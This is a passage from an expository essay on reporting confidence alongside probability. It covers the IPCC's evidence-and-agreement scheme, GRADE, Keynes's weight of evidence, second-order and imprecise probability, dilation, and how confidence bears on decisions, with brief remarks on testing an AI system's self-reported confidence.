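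Respondents gave reliability, range, and responsiveness the same rating only 17% of the time. In a quarter of the forecasts, the ratings differed by at least three points. The supporting information gives correlations of 0.27 between reliability and range, 0.34 between reliability and responsiveness, and 0.53 between range and responsiveness.

Careless answers could also produce different ratings, so the researchers checked whether the differences depended on the question. They compared the ratings for 19 of the questions with those for the twentieth, after allowing for the stated probability, the other two ratings and each person's general habits. They found that 65% of the question effects were significant at the 0.05 level, when chance alone would produce about 5%. For the Clinton question, respondents thought their evidence was unusually reliable and their answers unusually unlikely to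 change, but also that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

This is good evidence that untrained people can tell the dimensions apart, although the effects were modest, the largest being about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. The wording may also have influenced the correlations. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and agreement meant more confidence for reliability but less for range and responsiveness. That habit would make reliability look more distinct from the other two, and make those two look more alike. It is less of a problem for the question effects, because the analysis allowed for each person's overall tendency.

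The reliability ratings also varied with likelihood. Other things being equal, people who gave a probability of 0% or 100% rated the reliability of their evidence about one point higher than people who said 50%. People who made extreme forecasts may have had better evidence, but they may also have mistaken their own certainty for good evidence.

The experiment did not test whether the ratings were right, so it can't settle this. On average, respondents gave Britain a 60% chance of formally leaving the European Union by the end of 2016, and they rated the reliability of their evidence at 3.82 out of 5, the fourth-highest rating among the twenty questions. Britain left in January 2020. One wrong forecast proves little, but respondents had read in the question that the country had no explicit timetable for leaving, so it is hard to see what reliable information supported the 60%. A proper test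 would compare the ratings with what respondents knew, or give them new information and see whose answers changed.

### The climate panel's evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a scheme that first keeps two of the dimensions separate and then merges them. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the steps.

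Chapter authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. These two ratings correspond roughly to the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. The authors can then combine the ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence should generally rise with more evidence and more agreement, but there is no formula. Under the guidance, readers should not interpret a confidence level as a probability.

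Likelihood has a separate scale, on which "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%. Whether authors should use this scale depends on how much they know.

| What the authors can establish | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
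| An order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, for which confidence should be high or very high |

ICD 203 calls for a likelihood and then a statement about its basis, whether that basis is strong or weak. The climate panel's guidance allows a probability only when the basis is good. It also forbids using "about as likely as not", which covers 33–66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Under the panel's rules, the election forecaster with rigorous polls could call the race about even, but the uninformed one would have to report limited evidence and give no odds.

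This prevents a guess from looking like a measurement, but readers who must act anyway still need a probability, and if the experts don't give one, they will have to supply their own. The guidance also lets authors omit the confidence level when they give a likelihood with high or very high confidence. A reader who doesn't know this rule can't tell that a missing label means confidence is high.

The rule is also less strict than the table suggests, because authors sometimes publish a likelihood term with a lower confidence level. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a finding that a certain amount of warming is "very unlikely", followed by "medium confidence".

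### Criticisms of the climate panel's scheme

The main criticism is that combining evidence and agreement into one label can hide which of them is lacking. "Robust evidence, low agreement" means scientists have studied a question thoroughly and still disagree, while "limited evidence, high agreement" means they agree about something that few have studied. Both could become medium confidence, even though more research would probably help in the second case and the first may need a better theory.

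Kause and colleagues surveyed experts who were contributing to the panel's sixth round of reports. Between 210 and 247 of them rated each of seven combinations of evidence and agreement. Evidence influenced their choice of confidence level slightly more than agreement did. When both were high, 3% declined to give a level, compared with 14% when the evidence was robust but agreement was low. One respondent refused to use the combined scale, saying that evidence and agreement could not "be squashed into a single confidence statement". Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers.

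The experts write the panel's confidence statements, but many of them also treated the confidence level as an adjustment to the probability. When "likely" or "very unlikely" appeared with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence", they gave wider probability ranges that lay closer to 50%. Half of their ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell within the official limits, compared with 18% for "likely" with medium confidence. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent all the panel's authors.

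The panel's 2005 guidance may have encouraged this by attaching odds to the confidence levels, such as "about 8 out of 10". The 2010 guidance dropped the odds, but Kause and colleagues report that some authors in earlier interviews still considered the two scales interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgment about the quality of the likelihood. The meaning of the likelihoods is also disputed. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that they are neither all frequencies, as in classical statistics, nor all degrees of belief.

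People often misread likelihood terms even when no confidence level is attached. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) examined how people in Britain and Australia interpreted sentences from the panel's reports. Even with the conversion table in front of them, participants gave best estimates within the official ranges only 27% of the time in Britain and 25% in Australia.

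The IPCC has not replaced its 2010 guidance. Its *Background material* (2026), which members of a steering committee wrote for a February workshop, still refers to the guidance as the basis for confidence statements. In January 2026, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues proposed an update in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They write that authors often rely on expert judgment where they need a process that others could repeat. They recommend basing confidence on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise all the relevant studies by a stated method. Their proposal covers only quantitative studies of how past policies worked, but Mastrandrea, first author on the 2010 guidance, co-wrote it.

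### Certainty of evidence in medicine

Medicine has a more structured method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence about a treatment separately from the size of the treatment's effect. Suppose two drugs each appear to reduce the risk of a stroke from 10% to 8%. The evidence for the first drug comes from several large trials, while the evidence for the second comes from two small trials that lost track of many of their patients. A review using GRADE would report the same effect for both drugs but give the second a lower certainty rating.

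There are four ratings: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating if they find serious problems. The IPCC's background material lists the five domains they consider:

- Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as losing track of many patients.
- Inconsistency means that the studies give conflicting results.
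- Indirectness means that the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision means that the data are too few to fix the size of the effect.
- Publication bias means that studies with disappointing results may be missing.

GRADE gives reviewers a list of problems to look for, and they normally publish their reasons for lowering a rating. Readers can therefore see whether a "low" rating reflects bad studies or conflicting ones. A bare confidence level from an intelligence agency doesn't show this. Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* (2024), argue that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health science.

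The final rating still combines several dimensions. Bias, indirectness and missing studies affect the reliability of the evidence, while inconsistency and imprecision widen the range of plausible effects. GRADE originally defined high-quality evidence by its responsiveness to further research, which had to be very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. Later guidance defined it by how close the true effect probably is to the estimate. The two definitions can disagree, since a doubtful estimate may be unlikely to change if nobody can run another trial.

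The certainty rating isn't fully separate from effect size either. Reviewers can raise it for non-randomised studies when the effect is very large, because ordinary bias is less likely to explain such an effect. A review normally gives an interval around the effect, and a wide interval can also lower the rating. A reader who discounts the result for both the interval and the rating counts the same imprecision twice, as can happen with poor sources in intelligence reports.

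GRADE also applies to a narrower kind of question than intelligence analysts or general-purpose AI systems usually face. It is used to assess a body of studies about the average effect of a treatment. There is no comparable set of trials for an election or a possible war, so most of the checklist would need to be reinterpreted.

### What an AI system could report about itself

The IPCC's background material says that AI "cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings" because the ratings need human judgment, including knowledge that experts have not yet published, and because language models tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence is a reason to test a model's ratings, but it doesn't show that a model could never give useful ones. The document also treats confidence as a single thing, although an AI system may be able to report some dimensions of confidence much better than others.

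Reliability is easiest to examine when the system works from documents, because it can list them, and a tester can remove them and ask the question again. If the probability hardly changes, the answer probably depends on what the model learned in training. The answer may still be right, but the model has no list of the training texts behind it, so it can't describe the quality of that evidence as it can with documents.

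To show the range of opinion, a system can report disagreement among its sources, or developers can compare probabilities from several runs or several models. But models trained on similar texts may share the same mistake, which would make the range misleadingly narrow.

The most direct way to test a confidence level is to have the system predict how far its probability will move after another hour of searching, then do the search and compare. A system that ignores new evidence could pass this test by predicting almost no movement, so a tester would also need to supply evidence that ought to change the answer and check that it does.

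| System | Reliability of available evidence | Range of reasonable opinion | Responsiveness to new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | Yes, through sources and reasoning | Not a stated basis for confidence | Analysts may name developments that would change a judgment, but separately from the confidence level |
| British confidence ratings | Yes, through sources and rigour | Not a separate category | Yes, through the volatility of the subject |
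| IPCC | Yes, as evidence | Yes, as agreement | Not rated |
| GRADE | Yes, through bias, indirectness and missing studies | Partly, through inconsistency and imprecision | In the original definition, but not the later one |
| An AI system reporting on itself | Possible for documents it consults, much harder for what it learned in training | Possible from its sources or repeated runs, but shared errors can hide disagreement | Possible, and testable with further evidence |

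## Putting both statements into mathematics

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *The Weight of Arguments*, separated the two ideas decades before intelligence agencies did. He called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. Relevant new evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes used the metaphor that the probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight measures their sum.

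Suppose a clinic has given a new treatment to two patients, one of whom recovered, and an older treatment to 1,000 patients, of whom 500 recovered. The next patient's chance of recovery seems to be 50% with either treatment. In Keynes's terms, the difference between the favorable and unfavorable evidence is zero for both treatments, but the sum is 2 for the new treatment and 1,000 for the older one.

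Counting works here because every piece of evidence is of the same kind. Keynes thought that people often could not compare weights. They can if one body of evidence contains everything in the other and more, but there is no general way to say whether three opinion polls outweigh an informant's report. Using one scale of low, moderate and high confidence for every subject assumes that such comparisons are possible.

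Keynes also argued that a claim and its opposite always have the same weight, because evidence that comes close to proving one comes just as close to disproving the other. This gives a check on what a confidence level means. If an analyst has low confidence in the basis for an 80% chance that a government will fall, they must have equally low confidence in the basis for a 20% chance that it will survive. Someone who uses "confidence" to mean conviction will fail this check, because they will feel confident that the government will fall but not that it will survive.

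Keynes was unsure whether weight mattered much in practice, and he didn't offer a way to calculate it. Later writers have proposed several methods, which give different numbers for the same patients.

### A probability for each possible recovery rate

One approach assumes that each treatment has a fixed but unknown recovery rate and spreads belief over the possible rates. This is a second-order probability. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start (a uniform prior), then after s recoveries and f failures the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to

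pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.

For the new treatment this is p(1 − p), a low, broad hump, while for the older treatment it is a narrow spike at one half. The probability that the next patient will recover is the mean of this distribution. After n patients the mean is m = (s + 1)/(n + 2), as for the coin of unknown bias. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the plausible rates spread around the mean, is the square root of m(1 − m)/(n + 3).

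Both means are 0.5. The standard deviation is about 0.22 for the new treatment and 0.016 for the older one. There is a 95% chance that the new treatment's true rate lies between 9% and 91%. For the older treatment, the same range is 47% to 53%.

The spread affects predictions about several patients, though not the probability for the next patient alone. The chance that the next three will all recover is 20% with the new treatment and 12.5% with the older one. If all three recover, the likelihood that a fourth will recover rises to 71% for the new treatment but stays at 50% for the older one, to the nearest percentage point. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of stability "resilience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that resilience lets people who insist on exact probabilities represent the weight of evidence through the probabilities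 they would hold after learning something new.

For repeated trials like these, exact formulas link spread and resilience. If v is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), one more recovery changes the likelihood from m to m + v/m, and one more failure changes it to m − v/(1 − m). These formulas hold for any second-order distribution. For the new treatment v is 0.05, so a recovery raises the likelihood from 0.5 to 0.6. A forecaster who has never heard of second-order probability can therefore reveal the spread by answering one extra question: "What would you say if the next patient recovered?"

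However, a strong prior can make the spread small without much evidence, as with the person who accepts a trusted expert's opinion. If a doctor starts as though 50 of 100 earlier patients had recovered, the standard deviation after the same two patients is about 0.05 instead of 0.22.

The uniform prior isn't neutral either. Climate scientists can describe the same property of a cloud by how long ice stays in it or by how fast the ice falls, and the two quantities are inversely proportional. If every residence time is equally plausible, the fall rates are not, so a prior meant to express ignorance depends on which quantity someone chose. Keynes mocked Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the same (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the uniform prior, writing that it had "established the existence of God from the premiss of total ignorance".

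More evidence can even increase the spread. If a treatment fails with its first eight patients, the likelihood that the ninth will recover is 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the ninth patient does recover, the likelihood rises to 18% and the standard deviation to 0.11. The clinic now has more evidence but is less sure of the rate, because the result was surprising. Keynes made the same point with a quantity that could be any whole number from 5 to 9. Evidence that rules out 6 and 7 adds weight but can leave the remaining values further apart on average.

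Keynes had a deeper objection to explaining weight as the probability that a probability is right. He held that a probability is a relation between a claim and some evidence. If two patients' results support a probability of 50%, then 50% is the correct figure for that evidence, and later results can't make it wrong. The distribution for the treatments avoids this objection because it concerns the recovery rate, which is a fact about the world. An election that happens once has no such rate, so a second-order distribution for it needs another interpretation, such as the uncertainty about one's own future estimate that Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness.

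### A range instead of a single probability

Imprecise probability drops the assumption that a reasonable person must settle on a single probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that an exact probability can be unjustified even for someone who knows their own beliefs perfectly. He says that refusing to give one may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*).

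Levi represented such a person's beliefs by a credal set, which contains every probability distribution the person treats as admissible. The set is like a committee whose members each hold exact probabilities. The lower probability of a claim is the lowest figure any member gives, and the upper probability is the highest. Strictly, these are limits that the members' figures may approach without reaching. When new evidence arrives, each member updates in the usual way. The committee as a whole considers a claim more likely than not only if every member does.

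The upper probability of a claim equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. If the lower probability is 0.25 for "the patient will recover" and 0.25 for "the patient will not recover", the upper probability of recovery is 0.75. The gap of 0.5 between the upper and lower probabilities of recovery is the part that the evidence does not assign to either outcome. A single exact probability makes this gap zero, even when there is no evidence.

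The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field its name, developed a model that fits the two treatments. Each committee member starts as if they had already seen a small number of imaginary patients, c. The members agree on c but disagree about how many of these patients recovered. After s recoveries among n real patients,

lower probability = s/(n + c) and upper probability = (s + c)/(n + c).

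With c = 2, the range is 0.25 to 0.75 for the new treatment and about 0.499 to 0.501 for the older one. After three more recoveries, they become 0.57 to 0.86 and about 0.500 to 0.502. The uniform prior corresponds to a member who imagines one recovery and one failure, so the earlier figures of 0.5 and 0.71 lie inside the new treatment's ranges.

Walley's range for the older treatment, 49.9% to 50.1%, measures only how much the choice of prior still affects the prediction for the next patient. It is narrow because the prior hardly matters after 1,000 patients. Readers could easily take it to mean that the true recovery rate almost certainly lies between those two figures, but the second-order distribution shows that the rate could well be 48% or 52%. A report that gives a range of probabilities should therefore state what the range covers.

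The width of a range doesn't measure weight either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. Together they provide more evidence than either alone, but someone who takes both seriously may need a wide range. Walley's model avoids this problem because the width depends only on the number of patients, but for the same reason the width can't show whether the evidence conflicts.

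Researchers in machine learning use both approaches. A common technique is to train several neural networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and collect a probability from each. In their teaching slides *SIPTA Summer School*, Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) show how the lowest and highest of these figures can serve as lower and upper probabilities. If five networks put the chance of rain at 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 80%, the range is 40% to 80%. The slides contrast a second-order distribution, which assigns a degree of plausibility to each network, with a credal set, which specifies only which networks remain admissible.

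A range made this way can widen but never narrow as researchers add networks, even though the evidence stays the same, so its width depends partly on how many networks they train. Averaging the five figures to 57% would hide the disagreement, as averaging the Abbottabad estimates would have.

Averaging experts' probabilities can also make two events look related when every expert thinks they are independent. Suppose one expert gives each event a probability of one third, and another gives each two thirds. Since both treat the events as independent, they put the chance of both happening at one ninth and four ninths respectively, which average 5/18, or about 28%. But the average probability for each event is one half, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be one quarter. Keeping the two opinions separate avoids this problem but gives the reader more to interpret.

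### A range for each degree of confidence

An ordinary credal set either includes a probability or excludes it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that people should instead rank probabilities by how reliable they are. A person can then choose a threshold and keep only the probabilities that meet it. A more lenient threshold leaves a wider range, which contains the range left by a stricter one.

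They illustrated the idea with three tennis matches. In the first, the forecaster knows the players are evenly matched. In the second, the forecaster has never heard of either player. In the third, one player is far better, but the forecaster doesn't know which. A forecaster who must give a single figure would say 50% for all three.

For the even match, the most reliable probabilities are all close to 50%. For the unknown players, no probability is much more reliable than another. For the mismatch, probabilities near 0% and near 100% rank highest, and those in the middle rank low. A simple range would run from near 0% to near 100% for both the mismatch and the match between unknown players, so it can't distinguish them. Levi's version of the credal set can't either. It must include every weighted average of its members, so someone who admits 5% and 95% must also admit 50%.

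According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gärdenfors and Sahlin said little about where the rankings come from. Chau and colleagues describe a way to obtain them when there are data. Their method divides how well each candidate fits the data by how well the best candidate fits. Statisticians call this ratio relative likelihood, using "likelihood" in a technical sense. The best-fitting recovery rate is 50% for both treatments. The table gives the range of rates that meet each threshold.

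| Rates that remain | New treatment (1 of 2) | Older treatment (500 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Those that fit at least 90% as well as the best | 34–66% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Those that fit at least 50% as well | 15–85% | 48.1–51.9% |
| Those that fit at least 10% as well | 3–97% | 46.6–53.4% |

This gives the paired statement a clear mathematical form. Someone can say "34–66%" about the new treatment's recovery rate with low confidence, or "3–97%" with much higher confidence. For the older treatment, they can be equally confident in a range only about seven percentage points wide. Confidence now applies to the range, so a statement that gives one without the other is incomplete. The method needs no prior, but it needs data that each candidate probability can fit well or badly. For a single election, someone would have to rank the candidate probabilities by judgment instead.

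### Whether "almost certain" can go with low confidence

The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released called this pairing nonsensical, and the mathematics partly supports that view. A recovery rate, or any other probability p, lies between 0 and 1, so p² can't be larger than p. A second-order distribution with mean m therefore has a variance of at most m(1 − m). When the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.5. When the mean is 0.97, it can't exceed about 0.17, which is well below the 0.29 of a uniform distribution, so nobody can consistently give a claim a 97% probability and also consider every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible.

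The restriction is even tighter for ranges. If an analyst applies ICD 203's "almost certain" (95–99%) to every probability in a credal set, the range can be at most four percentage points wide.

Two people who both say 97% can still differ greatly in how they would respond to a surprise. The table applies the formulas for one more success or failure to three cases. In the last case, someone draws a coin from a box in which 97 of the 100 coins have two heads and the other three have two tails.

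| Basis for a 97% probability of success | Standard deviation | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prior and data worth 1,000 trials | 0.005 | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| A prior and data worth two trials | 0.10 | 98.0% | 64.7% |
| One coin from the box, where success means heads | 0.17 | 100% | 0% |

After a success, the probabilities in the first two cases remain close, but a failure lowers one by a tenth of a percentage point and the other by more than 32 points. A probability near 100% can fall much further than it can rise, so a forecaster who wants to know how fragile it is should ask how much an unexpected result would change it.

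An extreme probability can also rest on a base rate alone, as it did for the doctor who knew only how rare a disease was. If millions of health records show that 3% of people with a certain symptom have the disease, the doctor can tell a new patient with the symptom that they almost certainly don't have it. More records would hardly change the 97%, but a test could. If the test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a positive result would lower the probability that the patient is healthy to 78%, and a negative one would raise it to 99.7%. A perfect test would move it to 0% or 100%, so before taking that test the doctor's uncertainty about the future estimate would be as large as the formula allows.

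The doctor has excellent evidence about the population but almost none about this patient. "Almost certain, low confidence" makes sense if low confidence means nobody has examined this particular case. The opposite claim sounds less strange: "There is a 3% chance that you have the disease, but we haven't tested you for it." By Keynes's rule, the two claims have the same weight, so part of the apparent nonsense comes from the wording.

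### Dilation

With credal sets, new information can make a precise probability imprecise. Mathematicians call this dilation, and many philosophers find it hard to accept. The philosopher Roger White gave a well-known example in 2010. Someone takes a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. They paint over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. On the heads side they write whichever is true, the claim or its opposite, and they write the other on the tails side. Before the toss, your probability for heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with the claim facing up.

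The coin has now landed heads if and only if the claim is true. You know nothing about the claim, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1, and your probability for heads must now have the same range. The range would also have been 0 to 1 if the opposite had landed face up, so you knew before the toss that you would end up with that range. This seems to violate the principle that your present beliefs should match what you expect to believe later.

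In a less artificial version, a fair coin lands out of sight and an informant says "heads". The informant either always tells the truth or always lies, and you have no idea which. The chance of heads now equals the chance that the informant is truthful, so if you can't put a figure on that, you can't put a figure on heads either.

Defenders of imprecise probability add that each committee member updates sensibly. In White's example, a member who gives the claim a 90% probability will move to 90% for heads on seeing the claim and to 10% on seeing its opposite. The member is equally likely to see either one, so their expected probability is still 50%. The set of opinions after seeing the claim also differs from the set after seeing its opposite, because the members who move up in one case move down in the other. The problem arises only if someone reduces each set to its range of probabilities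 for heads.

Someone who uses exact probabilities can avoid dilation by giving the informant a 50% chance of being truthful, which keeps the probability of heads at 50%. But its resilience still changes. Learning whether the informant is honest would have had no effect on the probability of heads before they spoke, but afterwards it would reveal how the coin landed. Dilation therefore reflects a real change in what the probability depends on, even if widening it to the whole range from 0 to 1 is an awkward way to show that change.

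It does have a drawback. The mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never makes decisions worse on average for someone with exact probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dilation undermines this result, although Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that part of it still holds.

### Complete ignorance and belief inertia

Evidence can also fail to narrow a credal set. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and a person starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the first. They then see evidence that is nine times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. A committee member who began at 50% moves to 90%, but one who began at 0.1% moves only to 0.9%. After the update, each probability between 0 and 1 is still held by some member, so the range is still 0 to 1. More evidence of the same kind doesn't narrow it. Philosophers call this belief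 inertia.

The same thing would happen with the treatments if there were no limit on how strongly committee members could hold their initial views. One member might start as if a million earlier patients had all failed to recover. After 500 recoveries among 1,000 real patients, that member would still put the chance of recovery at about 0.05%. Walley's model avoids this by limiting every member to two imaginary patients. Its range for the first patient is still 0 to 1, but it narrows as results come in because the real patients outweigh the imaginary ones. Walley thought complete ignorance was a "rather trivial" state and nearly complete ignorance was a more useful starting point.

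The limit is hard to justify. With one imaginary patient instead of two, the range for the new treatment would be 33% to 67% instead of 25% to 75%, and the evidence doesn't determine which is right. Philosophers often defend credal sets by arguing that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, but a limit chosen to make learning possible depends on more than the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia is more widespread than people had thought and hard to avoid without giving up that principle. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of credal sets.

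Another solution is to remove committee members whose starting opinions made the actual results extremely improbable. The member who imagined a million failures would be among the first removed. Like the thresholds for the treatments, this discards candidates that fit the data badly, and someone still has to choose the cut-off. That may be acceptable in a practical report if everyone uses the same cut-off and readers know what it is, since a range that stays at 0 to 100% after 1,000 patients would be useless.

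### Whether imprecise evidence requires imprecise belief

Adam Elga, who argues against imprecise probability mainly on the basis of betting, invented a case in which any exact figure seems absurd. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing in this evidence favours 44% over 21% or 78% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers conclude that the only reasonable response is a range.

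In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) objects that the evidence doesn't favour any exact range either. If it can't justify exactly 44%, it can't justify choosing 20% to 80% over 20% to 80.001%. One reply Carr considers is that the evidence permits many ranges, but then it could equally permit many exact probabilities. Another is that the only correct range is 0 to 1 unless someone knows the objective chances, but people almost never know those, and they can still reasonably think some things more likely than others. A third is to blur the edges of the range by giving some probabilities in it more weight than others.

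Carr finds the last reply the most natural but argues that it gives up the original position. The weights look just like a person's ordinary probabilities about which figure the evidence supports. A person can have an exact probability and still be unsure whether it is the right one. According to Carr, this uncertainty does everything imprecise probability was meant to do.

Walley answered the worry about exact edges by treating a range as an incomplete description of someone's beliefs. On this reading, the edges reflect how far the person has worked out their view, and the evidence doesn't have to determine them. Carr accepts that this differs from the position under attack, which is that the evidence itself requires a range. Walley's weaker reading may be enough for someone who reports a probability to others.

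Carr's argument also leaves room for two separate statements, since a person with an exact probability can still report how sure they are that the evidence supports it. But how sure they are is not the same as the weight of the evidence. A doctor who has seen one recovery in two patients may be quite sure that 50% is the right probability given those results, and still know very little about how well the treatment works.

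## What confidence in the evidence changes in a decision

Someone who must choose once and can't learn more first may not need to know how good the evidence is. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that acting on a claim gains 10 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false, while doing nothing gains 0. If the likelihood is 60%, acting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, whether the evidence behind the 60% is strong or weak, so the theory recommends acting.

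Doubt about the 60% doesn't change the answer either. Suppose the right probability is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. Acting is worth 8 at 90% and −4 at 30%, so the average is again 2. The same holds for any spread of probabilities with a mean of 60%, because the value of acting rises in a straight line with the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue for reporting confidence, but they accept that in classical decision theory the reliability of the evidence doesn't directly affect the choice.

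For a decision like this, adding a separate statement of confidence could even do harm. A reader who sees "60%, low confidence" may refuse to act and give up an expected gain of 2, although the 60% already allows for the weak evidence.

The argument assumes that the payoff depends on a single event. Suppose instead that a clinic wins a prize only if its next three patients all recover. Its chance of winning is 20% with the new treatment from the earlier example and 12.5% with the older one, although each patient has a 50% chance of recovering with either. The argument also assumes that there is nothing more to learn, which is true less often than the first assumption.

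### The value of waiting

Suppose a month of inquiry would move the 60% estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. At 90%, the decision-maker acts and expects to gain 8. At 30%, they would expect to lose 4 by acting, so they do nothing and get 0. Waiting is therefore worth 4 on average, compared with 2 for acting now. If the inquiry couldn't move the estimate, waiting would be no better than acting now.

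| Where inquiry could move a 60% estimate | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Gain from inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 60% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| To 70% or 50%, with equal chance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| To 90% or 30%, with equal chance | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| To 100% (60% chance) or 0% (40% chance) | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Inquiry has value only if it could change the choice. In the second row, the inquiry would change the estimate but has no value, because acting breaks even at 50% and neither result would take the estimate below that. In the third row, the inquiry has a one-in-two chance of preventing an action worth −4, so it is worth 2.

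Waiting can also mean losing the opportunity. If the chance of losing it during the month is d, then in the third row waiting is worth 4 × (1 − d), which is better than acting now as long as d is below 50%.

This calculation uses one of the three dimensions of confidence, responsiveness to new information. A "low confidence" label that reflects poor sources doesn't show whether better sources are available.

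Low confidence can also be a reason to act, because trying something can teach you about it. Suppose a doctor has two patients to treat in turn, and an older treatment and a new one each have a 50% likelihood of recovery. If both patients get the older treatment, the expected number of recoveries is 1. If the first patient gets the new treatment and recovers, the likelihood of recovery with it rises to 60%, so the doctor can use it again. If the first patient doesn't recover, the doctor can go back to the older treatment. The expected number of recoveries is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05. Starting with the new treatment is slightly better for the two patients together because the doctor knows less about it.

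### Combining several estimates

Confidence in the evidence also matters to someone who receives more than one estimate. Suppose one doctor has seen 8 of 10 patients recover with a treatment and says 80%, while another has seen 400 of 1,000 recover and says 40%. If the patients are all different people with similar conditions, 408 of 1,010 have recovered, or about 40%, whereas the plain average of the two estimates is 60%. To get the 40% figure from the two percentages, a reader has to weight each one by its number of patients, and so needs to know those numbers.

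These weights depend on how much evidence each estimate is already based on, which Keynes called weight. If an estimate is unlikely to change only because nobody can investigate further, it deserves little weight.

The reader also needs to know whether the estimates share evidence. Suppose two analysts each start at 50% and evidence moves each of them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, combining it gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they both read the same report, the answer is still 80%. The reader can't tell which figure is right from the analysts' likelihoods and confidence levels, so a paired statement should also name its main sources.

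### Caution when the probability is unknown

Many people treat a well-founded 50% differently from a guess of 50%, even when they can learn nothing more. Daniel Ellsberg described an example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown proportion. You name a colour, choose an urn and win $100 if you draw that colour. Many people prefer the urn with known proportions whichever colour they name.

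No single probability can explain this preference. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think black has less than a 50% chance too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that most decision theorists consider it misguided.

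In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that makes the preference consistent, the maximin rule for expected utility. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected utility across all the probabilities in a credal set, then chooses the option for which this figure is highest. If the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 25% and 75%, a bet on either red or black could be worth as little as $25. A bet on the known urn is worth $50, so the decision-maker chooses it.

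The maximin rule lets confidence in the evidence directly affect the choice, but it can be extremely cautious. Someone whose range for a claim is 0 to 100% would refuse a bet that wins $1 million if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. The rule also leads a doctor to prefer the older treatment because of its evidence, although the doctor with two patients had a reason to try the new one.

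Brian Hill has proposed a more flexible rule, under which people need more confidence in the beliefs they act on when the stakes are higher. The rule uses nested ranges like those of Gärdenfors and Sahlin. A person can rely on a narrow range held with little confidence for a small decision, but must use a wider range, held with more confidence, for a large one.

In the ranges given earlier, the new treatment's recovery rate is 34–66% with low confidence and 3–97% with much higher confidence. A small bet gains 30 if the next patient recovers and loses 10 otherwise. At 34% the bet is worth 3.6, so even a cautious person who judges it by the lowest rate in the range accepts. If both payoffs are 1,000 times larger and the person uses the wider range, the bet is worth −8,800 at 3%, and the same person refuses. For the older treatment, the wider range starts at 46.6%, where the large bet is worth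 8,640, so the person accepts it.

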